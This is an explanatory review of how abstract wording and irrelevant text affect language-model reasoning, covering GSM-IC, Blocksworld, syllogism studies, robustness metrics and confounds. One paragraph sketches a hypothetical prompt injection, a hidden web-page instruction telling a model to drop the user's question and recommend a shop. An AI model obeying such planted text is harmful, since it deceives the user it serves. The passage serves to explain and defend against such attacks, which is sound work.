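# How abstract wording and irrelevant text affect language model reasoning, and whether chain-of-thought prompting helps

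## What do semantic abstraction and prompt overloading do to a prompt?

Semantic abstraction and prompt overloading both change a prompt without changing the correct answer. A prompt is the text given to a large language model (a program trained to continue text), usually a question with some instructions. Semantic abstraction replaces the meaningful words of a task with symbols, random strings or invented words but keeps the task's structure. Prompt overloading adds text that is irrelevant to the answer. Researchers use both to measure robustness, which is how little a model's answers change when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter.

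Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) use both terms in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, which tests more than 20 models on questions about cause and effect. In every question, two independent causes share an effect, a structure called a collider. The original questions use causes and effects from economics, sociology or the weather. Semantic abstraction replaces their names with strings of ten random characters, such as u8jzPde0Ig. Prompt overloading inserts irrelevant sentences into the description, such as a remark about what banks charge for loans in a problem that has nothing to do with banks. The models answered both with and without writing out their reasoning first.

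### One problem in four versions

Arithmetic shows the two changes more plainly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a dataset called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of grade-school word problems. One problem concerns the ages of Jessica and Claire. Here it is, lightly reworded, with two further versions in invented words:

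| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Jessica is six years older than Claire. Claire will turn 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now? |
| Abstract | Vorn's dasp is six higher than Plim's dasp. Every dasp rises by one each teb. In two tebs Plim's dasp will be 20. What is Vorn's dasp now? |
| Overloaded | Jessica is six years older than Claire. Claire will turn 20 in two years. Twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now? |
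| Abstract and overloaded | Vorn's dasp is six higher than Plim's dasp. Every dasp rises by one each teb. In two tebs Plim's dasp will be 20. Twenty tebs ago the dasp of Plim's kerl was three times Vorn's dasp. What is Vorn's dasp now? |

The answer is 24 in every version. Claire will be 20 in two years, so she is 18 now, and Jessica is six years older. The sentence about the father doesn't affect the answer. An original problem and an altered version with the same correct answer form a matched pair, and most robustness experiments compare a model's answers within such pairs.

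The abstract version adds a sentence stating that every dasp rises by one each teb. Anyone who reads "years old" knows that a person's age goes up by one a year, but nobody knows this about a dasp, so the text has to supply the rule. Without it, the problem would have no solution, and a wrong answer would not count against the model. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, note a similar difficulty with some logic puzzles, where switching to nonsense words substantially changes the inferences that the solver has to make. A careful abstraction therefore replaces the familiar words and states any necessary information they implied.

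### Why change the words at all?

A model that answers 24 may have worked through the relations between the quantities, or it may have seen so many age problems in training that the phrasing alone was enough to trigger the right calculations. The correct answer doesn't show which happened, but removing the phrasing while keeping the relations should cause a model that depended on the phrasing to start failing.

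In 1998 Drew McDermott introduced problems with disguised names into the International Planning Competition, a contest between programs that work out sequences of actions, to check that the entrants could handle any domain. Renaming makes no difference to such programs because they use names only as labels. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) applied the test to language models using Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about picking up blocks and stacking them in a given order. They argue that a model that is really reasoning should still succeed when the names change, and that one that then fails was probably matching patterns.

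Changing the names in a problem can also affect people's reasoning. Psychologists call it a content effect when people's accuracy depends on what a problem is about, even though its logical form stays the same. The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule to check is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Most people correctly choose D, but far more of them also choose 3 than 7. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people choose beer and 16. Even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary versions right in a study cited by Lampinen and colleagues, who also found content effects in language models.

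So a drop in accuracy after abstraction shows that the familiar words had been helping the model answer. It does not show that the model was doing no reasoning, because the same argument would imply that the mathematicians weren't reasoning either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content, in both people and models. This fits the human evidence better than the view that a system either reasons or merely matches patterns.

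### Meaningless, unrelated and misleading words

Researchers have replaced familiar words with several kinds of substitutes, but only the use of meaningless terms, such as random strings, is semantic abstraction as defined above. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the operators and keywords of a small programming language with another kind of meaningless term, letters of the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. A model can learn what such a symbol does only from the rules in the prompt.

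When a prompt replaces a term with an unrelated but familiar word, the solver has to set aside that word's ordinary meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues used random names in one version of Blocksworld, but in another "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and being on the table became "planet". The difficulty depends a great deal on the words chosen. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the model QwQ-32B one set of puzzles under 15 renamings, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words formed natural opposites, such as "open" and "close", or fit together into a coherent story, such as one about a court case or a gardening year.

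When one of the renamings used random strings, the model instead identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other renamings. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some disguised version of the puzzle was in the model's training data. If so, a prompt full of meaningless words can still be familiar to the model, and a good score on it is weaker evidence of abstract reasoning than it appears.

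Finally, a term's usual meaning can directly contradict the task. Thimmaiah and colleagues include a condition in which the plus sign means subtraction, so 2+2 equals 0. *Semantic Deception* (2025) redefines digits and arithmetic operators using new symbols, some of them words with misleading associations, and then tests models on very simple sums. If the age problem began with a note that "younger" means "older", and then stated that Jessica is six years younger than Claire, the answer would still be 24, but a model that used the word's ordinary meaning would answer 12. Such conflicts are useful to experimenters because they produce a recognisable wrong answer. They also demand more than abstraction does, since the model has to ignore a familiar meaning as well as follow a new rule. Failure on misleading words is therefore poor evidence of how a model would do with meaningless ones.

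Meaningless symbols also lengthen a prompt, because rare characters and random strings break into more tokens than common words do. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' set of human-written programs, the median length rose from 81 tokens to 142 with the Caucasian Albanian letters but stayed at 81 with the swapped operators. A model may therefore do worse on the abstract version partly because the input is longer and stranger, and they ran a separate experiment on this point.

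### Filler, distractors and planted instructions

Added text varies in how much it looks like part of the task. Neutral filler is unrelated to the task. The clearest example is lorem ipsum, the printer's dummy Latin that Dettki and colleagues inserted into some of their prompts. A distractor resembles task information in its topic, names or numbers but doesn't change the answer. The sentence about Claire's father resembles task information in all three ways. Shi and colleagues varied these features separately: the added sentence could be on or off topic, mention strangers or people connected with the characters, and contain numbers similar in size to those in the problem or very different.

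*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tests a wider range of irrelevant text in longer prompts. Gao and colleagues place one passage that contains the answer to a question among many that do not, and they vary the difficulty of the other passages. The easiest repeat a few words about green grass and blue sky. Random Wikipedia passages, which are real prose full of names and facts but have no link to the question, are harder. The hardest are passages that a keyword search returned for the question. Gao and colleagues had another language model remove any of these that contained the answer in some form, because text that helps with the answer is not irrelevant.

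These tests have a practical purpose. Exam questions normally contain only what the student needs, but Shi and colleagues point out that problems elsewhere come with related information that may or may not matter, and the solver has to sort it. Models of the time did worse when a problem included even one irrelevant sentence. Current systems take in much more text. Gao and colleagues note that research tools that search on a user's behalf often gather over 100,000 tokens before they write a reply, and some of that text is on topic but useless. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, add faulty tool output and leftover conversation to what a working system has to ignore. Few users send lorem ipsum or write in random strings, so filler and semantic abstraction are mainly diagnostic tools. If filler does less damage than a distractor of equal length, the difference comes from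 the distractor's resemblance to the task rather than its length.

Irrelevant text differs from injected instructions, which ask the model to do something other than its task. For example, someone trying to take control of a model might hide an instruction in a web page to drop the user's question and recommend a certain shop. The test there is whether the model obeys, whereas the sentence about Claire's father contains no instruction and tests whether the model still answers 24. A rule that the model must never follow commands found in retrieved documents would protect it against the web page but not against the sentence about the father. Lee and colleagues use only random documents, irrelevant chat histories and text written to resemble the question, none of it added with hostile intent. The chat histories are a borderline case because old conversations are full of requests, but nobody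 wrote those requests to divert the model from its present task.

### Direct answers, chains of thought and reasoning models

In direct prompting, the model gives only the answer. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets it to write out the steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems before the one they wanted answered. In one solved problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. For direct prompting, they included only the answer, 11. For CoT prompting, they also included the steps: 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. With direct prompting, the model answered 27. With CoT prompting, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got the correct answer, 9.

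A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. The model can therefore use an intermediate result it has written in the next step. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting helps. They had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, to test whether the extra computation was enough by itself. They also had models write the reasoning after the answer, to test whether it only helped them recall useful knowledge. Neither variant did much better than direct prompting on the word problems, which suggests that the steps help because the answer builds on them.

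Chain-of-thought prompting also works without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised a 2022 GPT-3 model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0%, but the instruction can be added to any task without preparation. Dettki and colleagues use a version of it.

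CoT prompting could plausibly make a model more robust or less. A model that writes out its steps might write that a dasp behaves like an age, then solve the problem about Vorn and Plim as usual. It might also write that Claire's father is irrelevant. But it might instead start computing his age, and later steps could then use that number.

Reasoning models complicate the question further because developers have trained them, by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being asked to. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. To test whether CoT helps an ordinary model, researchers compare its answers with and without written reasoning. A reasoning model may reason at length under both prompts, in which case telling it to think step by step asks for something it would do anyway. If the instruction then makes no difference, reasoning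 may still help the model, because it also reasoned in the condition labelled "direct". A better test would vary the amount of reasoning, by switching it off or limiting its length where the model allows this, or would compare the reasoning model with a similar one that lacks the special training. Some of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested have a setting for how much to reason, which the researchers left at the provider's default. For those models, a direct prompt limits what appears in the reply, but the model may still have reasoned first.

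## How is robustness measured?

Researchers have no agreed method for measuring robustness. Kumar and Mishra (2025) surveyed the field in *Robustness in Large Language Models* and found no standard definition and no unified metrics. They formally define robustness as how far a model's output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes. A model can be stable without being correct, for example if it wrongly answers 12 to both the original and the overloaded version of the problem about Jessica and Claire. Most metrics count correct answers, so they do not suit tasks with no correct answer, such as the causal judgments that Dettki and colleagues collected.

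### Building the test

A robustness test starts with matched pairs of problems, each an original and an altered version. For *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) built 677 pairs from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They swapped the characters' names in 341 problems and changed the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Shi and colleagues made 58,052 altered problems from 100 originals by filling in sentence templates.

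A language model can write more natural changes to a problem than a template can, but the changes are less predictable. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, asked a model for changes at five levels of severity, then relabelled each problem by how much of its text had changed. For example, a paraphrase requested at level 3 might be relabelled level 2.

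The next step is to check that the correct answer has stayed the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) requires that a change leave the expected answer as it was and not remove any information the solver needs. Shi and colleagues checked their sentences by hand. Golsefid relied on automatic checks, some by language models, and 1,200 of the 5,673 candidate problems (21%) failed. Since a language model can also misjudge a change, the *Brittlebench* team had three experts label a sample of the changes most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words.

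The model then answers both members of each pair twice, once with direct prompting and once with CoT prompting. This gives four accuracies, and leaving any out limits what the test can show. Shi and colleagues tested CoT and several other ways of writing out a solution, but not direct prompting. Their results therefore show that CoT did not prevent distraction, but they don't show whether CoT reduced it. In Golsefid's tests, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only a final answer, while GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps. Irrelevant text harmed GPT-4o mini's performance far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether writing out the steps contributed.

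Each condition also needs repeated runs, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Many researchers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, as *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) did with 23 models. That makes runs more repeatable but yields only one sample of each model's behaviour, and some models, including o4-mini, don't offer the setting. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran its main experiments three times with different random selections of problems and changes. Golsefid ran the original problems three times but the altered ones only once.

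Finally, the researcher compares the answers within each pair. Suppose a model's accuracy on 100 problems falls from 80% to 70% when the prompts contain irrelevant text. If the text had no real effect, any problem whose result changed would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If ten problems changed and all went from right to wrong, that would be as rare as ten coin tosses all landing the same way, about 1 in 500. If 30 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same amount, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. This calculation is McNemar's test, and it needs the individual answers as well as the two averages.

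The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not when many altered versions come from one original. Failures on forty versions of one hard problem are weaker evidence of a poor model than failures on forty different problems. The analysis should therefore group versions by original problem, for example by resampling whole problems rather than single answers to estimate uncertainty.

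### Drops, flips and three kinds of accuracy

The absolute drop is the accuracy on the original problems minus the accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the original accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with CoT prompting, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its absolute drop was 22.6 points and its relative drop was 24%.

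Shi and colleagues define three further measures. One is micro accuracy, the share of all altered problems that the model solves, which was 72.4% in this case. Another is normalised accuracy, which divides micro accuracy by the accuracy on the original problems, giving 72.4 / 95 = 76.2%. Normalised accuracy and the relative drop add up to 100%, so they carry the same information. Normalising can reverse a ranking. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, solved fewer of the altered problems (68.4%) but had a higher normalised accuracy (about 85%) because it had solved only 80% of the originals.

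Macro accuracy is much stricter. It groups the altered problems by the original they came from and counts a group as solved only if the model solves every problem in it. With CoT prompting, code-davinci-002 solved almost three quarters of the altered problems, but its macro accuracy was 6% because it got at least one altered version wrong for 94 of the 100 originals.

Macro accuracy depends heavily on the number of versions of each problem. Shi and colleagues used a sample of 4,000 altered problems, or about 40 for each original. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each version, it would solve all 40 only about 13% of the time, even if the irrelevant sentences had no effect. When they counted only the versions with off-topic sentences, the macro accuracy of code-davinci-002 rose from 6% to 33%. Off-topic sentences do less harm, but the model also had fewer versions of each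 problem to get wrong. Macro accuracies from two tests are comparable only if both tests have the same number of versions per problem.

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. For example, a model might solve 80 of 100 problems, then, after a rewording, fail 12 of those and solve 12 it had previously failed. Its accuracy would be 80% both times and its absolute drop would be zero, even though 24 answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

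The share of answers that flip would reveal this, but researchers define a flip differently. Han and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong. In the imaginary case, their flip rate would be 12% and would leave out the 12 gains. On their 677 real pairs, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had flip rates between 28.8% and 45.1%. Any random variation in the answers produces some flips from right to wrong, so this rate can be above zero even when a change does no harm on average. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) counts every departure from the model's own first answer, including a switch from one wrong number to another. Flip rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

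Golsefid also measures a collapse point, the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline. GPT-4o mini solved 89.3% of the original problems, so its threshold was about 71%. Its accuracy fell below that at the first level of irrelevant but plausible sentences and at the third level of longer padding. Tying the threshold to each model's baseline makes strong and weak models easier to compare, though a fall to 79% of the baseline counts as a collapse and a fall to 81% does not.

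### Does chain of thought reduce the damage or only raise the score?

CoT prompting can make a model more accurate without making it more robust. If it raises accuracy by 20 points on both the original and the altered problems, the altered wording still lowers accuracy by as many points as it does with direct prompting. To test whether CoT reduces this drop, a researcher has to compare the drop under the two types of prompting. This is a test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the type of prompting, and its result can depend on how the researcher measures the drop.

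Suppose a change in wording lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 45% with direct prompting, and from 90% to 80% with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Measure of damage | Direct (60% to 45%) | CoT (90% to 80%) | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 10 points | CoT |
| Relative drop | 25% | 11% | CoT |
| Growth in errors | 40% to 55%, or 1.4 times | 10% to 20%, or 2 times | Direct |
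| Fall in log-odds | 0.61 | 0.81 | Direct |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They fall from 1.5 to 0.82 with direct prompting and from 9 to 4 with CoT prompting. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, falls by 0.61 with direct prompting and by 0.81 with CoT. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for right and wrong answers, uses log-odds. A researcher who fits one to these numbers would therefore report that CoT makes the model less robust, although subtracting the percentages leads to the opposite conclusion.

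Neither would have made a mistake. Someone choosing how to prompt a model mostly wants correct answers, and CoT gives more of them with either wording, but someone who pays staff to correct the errors might care more that the altered wording doubles the staff's work. The general claim that CoT "makes models more robust" is not justified when the measures disagree. If a paper reports all four accuracies, readers can at least calculate each measure themselves.

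The measures usually agree when the two types of prompting start from similar accuracies, or when one loses far more than the other. Zhu and colleagues provide an example of each, though they tested typos rather than abstract wording or irrelevant text. They gave GPT-4o 100 problems from each of several benchmarks, with about one word in ten misspelt. On GSM8K, swapping adjacent letters lowered accuracy from 42% to 40% with direct prompting and from 90% to 70% with CoT prompting. CoT was less robust by all four measures, although it remained far more accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, typing errors lowered accuracy from 91% to 76% with direct prompting and from 92% to 85% with CoT, so CoT was more robust by all four measures.

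A difference can be due to chance even when the measures agree. If the accuracies came from independent samples, the 18-point difference between the two drops on GSM8K would have a standard error of about 9 points, and the 8-point difference on PIQA would have one of about 7. The GSM8K result would then be borderline, and the PIQA result could easily be chance. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K with direct prompting rose from 42% to 50% when typing errors were added, which is more likely to be noise than a real improvement. Comparing two drops takes a larger sample than measuring one, because the comparison includes the sampling error of four accuracies instead of two.

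### Confounds and how to control for them

Accuracy may drop for a reason other than the one the researcher is testing. For instance, the added text might reasonably affect the answer, in which case a solver who uses it has not been distracted. Critics have made this objection to GSM-NoOp, a set of maths problems with added clauses that look relevant. One control is to have people who do not know the purpose of the test solve the altered problems, and to discard any problem on which they no longer agree with the original answer. Supposedly distracting text can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top candidates for continuing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but shifted to "Spanish" and "Spain" when the phrase followed a sentence about the main language of Russia.

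Distractors also make a prompt longer, so a test of their effect needs a comparison with neutral filler of the same length. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for typos, which lengthen a prompt because models split misspelt words into more tokens. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of 500 GSM8K problems with clean prompts of about 59 tokens. Lengthening the prompts to 62 tokens reduced this to 66.2% with neutral words and 64.2% with typos.

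They conclude that splitting words, rather than lengthening the prompt, harms performance. This comparison supports that only weakly, because the 2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, and prompts with swapped letters, also 62 tokens long, scored 68.2%, higher than the padded prompts. Their stronger evidence comes from a regression on 4,160 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem. The amount of splitting predicted failure even after they controlled for the change in length.

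Random strings are meaningless, but they also split into many tokens, and either property could lower accuracy. A researcher testing semantic abstraction can separate the two by using several kinds of meaningless name, including single letters, which usually take up one token each. If accuracy falls with the random strings but not with the letters, lack of meaning is probably not the cause.

Zhu and colleagues also tested odd-looking text where it cannot affect the answer, using the irrelevant sentences of GSM-IC. Swapping letters in the parts of the problem that the solver needed lowered four models' scores by 21.0 points on average, while swapping letters in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered them by only 2.5. The drop also depends on more than the number of pieces the words are split into. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.3-70B lost 16 points to swapped letters and only 4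 to the kind of errors that text-scanning software makes, even though the scanning errors split the words into more pieces. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors leave the kinds of fragments the model has often seen before.

If a model saw the original problems in training, it may have memorized some of the answers. This inflates its accuracy on the originals, so part of the drop on the altered versions is due to memorization rather than the change in wording. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites results in which GPT-4 scored 65% on published physics questions from the SciEval benchmark and 26% on newly generated ones. To address this, researchers can write new originals, with new names and numbers, and build the matched pairs from those. Fodor warns that even this may not be enough, because a model can learn the form of a benchmark's questions as well as their answers.

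Some correct replies are marked wrong because the scoring program fails to find the answer in them. A reply that consists of one number is easy to read, but a reply with six lines of working contains many numbers. Golsefid's program looks for either of two standard formats and otherwise takes the last number it finds. This fallback recovers correct answers in unexpected formats, but it can also pick up a number that the model didn't give as its answer. If CoT prompting or strange wording causes more badly formatted replies, measured accuracy will fall even if the reasoning is just as good. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the share of unreadable answers for each of the four conditions and checking a sample of replies by hand.

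Sampling noise flips some answers even between two runs of an identical prompt, so measuring the effect of a rewording requires a baseline count of those flips. If 8% of answers change between identical prompts and 12% change after a rewording, only the additional 4 percentage points can be attributed to the rewording. Few published flip rates include such a baseline. Han and colleagues, for example, ran each problem once at temperature zero.

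The last confound is that models may reason even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. GPT-4o scored 42% on clean GSM8K problems with a direct prompt, but 85% with the prompt Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments, presumably because that prompt let it write out its steps. Researchers can control for this in reasoning models by switching the reasoning off.

Zhu and colleagues measured how typing errors affect GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in 2026. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Because the starting points are almost equal, the model was less robust with reasoning by all four measures of damage. However, each benchmark had only 100 problems, so the difference of about 5 points between the two drops is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

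### Comparing changes of equal severity

Researchers who want to know which kind of change does more damage need to compare changes of similar size, since a complete paraphrase will probably disturb a model more than an extra line break. Zhang and Guo attempted this across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method. They compared changes to the words that carry a question's meaning (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes to its presentation (reordered sentences, new formatting and an added irrelevant sentence). None of these five changes should alter the correct answer.

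Ten models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH (a harder mathematics benchmark), and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each model used both CoT prompting and ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions such as searches, which makes 60 combinations of model, benchmark, and prompting method. Zhang and Guo added eight more to compare different models for writing the changes. None of the 68 used direct prompting, so the results cannot show whether CoT makes a model more robust. They also don't cover semantic abstraction, because a synonym is still a meaningful word.

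To match the severity of the changes, Zhang and Guo calculated the edit distance between each original question and its altered version. This is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, scaled to the length of the text. Among changes to meaning-bearing words, it averaged 0.48 for paraphrases and 0.26 for synonyms. Among changes to presentation, it averaged 0.49 for an added sentence, 0.28 for reordering and 0.08 for formatting. For each combination, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers of the two kinds of change from each bin. If a bin had 12 changes to meaning-bearing words and 7 to presentation, for example, they would keep 7 of each. They then compared how often the model's answer differed from its answer to the original question under each kind of change.

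This method equalises how much of the text changes, but changes of the same size can make a question harder by different amounts. For example, a paraphrase and an added sentence can have the same edit distance, but the added sentence leaves every word of the original in place. Zhang and Guo partly address this by repeating the analysis with other measures of severity: token overlap, change in length, and the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings.

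After matching for severity, answers changed more often when the meaning-bearing words had changed, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. The difference was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. It was 18.9 points before matching and between about 19 and 21 points with every measure of severity. The amount of altered text therefore does not seem to explain the difference.

The true size of the difference is very uncertain. Without the Qwen models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, it shrinks to 11.1 points over 48 combinations, so the 20 Qwen combinations must average about 40 points. Qwen models are also over-represented, since the eight other models account for exactly 48 combinations and all eight extra combinations must therefore involve Qwen.

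Small Qwen models also wrote the paraphrases and synonyms and checked that the question was unchanged. If a paraphrase altered the question and the checker missed it, a model that correctly answered the new question would count as inconsistent. Changes to presentation were less prone to this error because a program made them by fixed rules. When a model from another family reviewed 1,486 of the Qwen judge's decisions, the two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to the second judge's decisions, the difference was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

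The abstract of an earlier version of *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) is more cautious than the current one, reporting that the result lost its statistical significance under a stricter analysis of grouped observations. Zhang and Guo also tested an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, with 200 questions per combination and an analysis they had fixed in advance. The difference was about 1 point in the four combinations where they had predicted a clear effect, and 0.4 points in the other two that used CoT or ReAct. The direction of the original finding may well be right, but 19.7 points is a poor guide to the difference to expect in a new model.

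## Do models answer worse when meaningful words are replaced by abstract ones?

Most models tested before 2025 did worse on abstract versions of a task. On one planning puzzle, models that had solved more than half of the problems solved almost none when the wording was abstract. The strongest models of 2026 lose far less on puzzles of this kind, and in one large test the loss is small enough to be due to chance. Familiar content can lead a model towards the right answer or away from it, so removing it can lower accuracy, raise it or make no difference.

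### Logic problems with familiar, conflicting and nonsense content

Lampinen and colleagues looked for content effects in three kinds of logic problem. The 2024 version of their study compared people with five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The table gives an example of each kind of problem in three forms. The nonsense items are illustrations that follow the same pattern.

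| Task | Familiar or believable | Conflicting or arbitrary | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas. | If puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles. | If vorns are bigger than plims, then plims are smaller than vorns. |
| Syllogism | All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays. | All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors. | All vorns teb. Some things that teb are plims. Therefore some vorns are plims. |
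| Wason cards | Anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. | A card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. | A card with a dasp on one side has a kerl on the other. |

In the comparison task, the solver chooses between two endings for a sentence. People and models were both highly accurate, including on the nonsense versions, and the content made no statistically significant difference.

In the syllogism task, the solver judges whether the conclusion follows. It follows in none of the three examples because, for example, the readers who write essays might not include any students. People often accept the argument about essays anyway, but are much less likely to accept the one about professors. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. All five models had a similar bias. They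 were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions, valid or not.

When an argument uses nonsense words, models can't judge it by whether its conclusion is believable, and some models had little else to rely on. The PaLM 2 models could still tell valid nonsense arguments from invalid ones fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla leaned strongly towards calling all of them valid.

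On the Wason task, Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 model did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The other two models showed the same tendency, but it was not quite significant. Some models did better with nonsense nouns than with arbitrary rules, and the PaLM 2 family sometimes did about as well with nonsense as with realistic rules. The nonsense comparisons are less reliable because the nonsense versions of the Wason task also require somewhat different inferences. Still, abstract wording was not always harder, and content mattered least on the easiest task.

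Later models still show content effects in syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. One original reads: "All calculators are machines; All computers are calculators; Therefore, some machines are not computers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In the nonsense variant, the conclusion is that some zimons are not glorps.

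On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when believability and validity agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the strongest models and as large as 46.9 points among the weaker ones. This gap can reflect more than belief bias, because the two groups (82 and 78 items) cover all 160 items, including 80 nonsense items whose conclusions Poddar and colleagues count as unbelievable. A model that merely tended to reject conclusions about nonsense terms such as "glorps" would therefore appear biased by its beliefs.

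Content effects also occur outside syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence for them across several inference rules of propositional logic, which deals with "if", "and", "or" and "not". They were also the subject of an international competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divide each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of its content effect, so a system keeps its full accuracy only if believability doesn't affect its answers.

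### Family relations without the family words

A syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, and its subject matter can only help or mislead the model. In other problems, a model can replace part of the reasoning with what it already knows about the familiar words. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested how far models depend on such knowledge in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, using family trees. One problem states that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, and gives the rule that the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt. The model has to judge whether Lisa is Bob's aunt.

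Anyone who knows what an aunt is can answer a question about aunts without reading the rule. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced the names of the relations with symbols such as r1 and r2, so the model had to find and apply the rule that links r1 and r2 to r3. They used ten family trees, each with about 35 basic facts, 300 true statements that follow from those facts, and 300 false statements. The models had to judge whether statements were true, work out a rule from examples, and identify the facts and rule that explained an observation.

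ChatGPT and GPT-4 did significantly better when relations kept their real names than when symbols replaced those names. They also struggled when the rules contradicted common sense. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on word meanings rather than formal reasoning.

In one of their side experiments, replacing people's names with symbols, so that Alice became e1, had little effect. Unlike the word "sister", the name Alice gives no clue about which other family relations hold. In another, the models had more trouble with random letters such as "lnqgv" than with r1, although both are meaningless. A symbol's unfamiliar look therefore seems to matter as well as its lack of meaning.

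A difference in format weakens the main comparison. Tang and colleagues used ordinary English in the meaningful condition and logical notation in the symbolic one, because those formats produced the best results in each condition. That choice is fair to the models, but the gap between the conditions does not isolate the effect of the names.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld allows a longer comparison because researchers have tested successive generations of models on disguised versions of it. In the best-known version, Mystery Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the usual words with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. These words still have meanings, so this is not strictly semantic abstraction. A randomised version uses meaningless strings instead.

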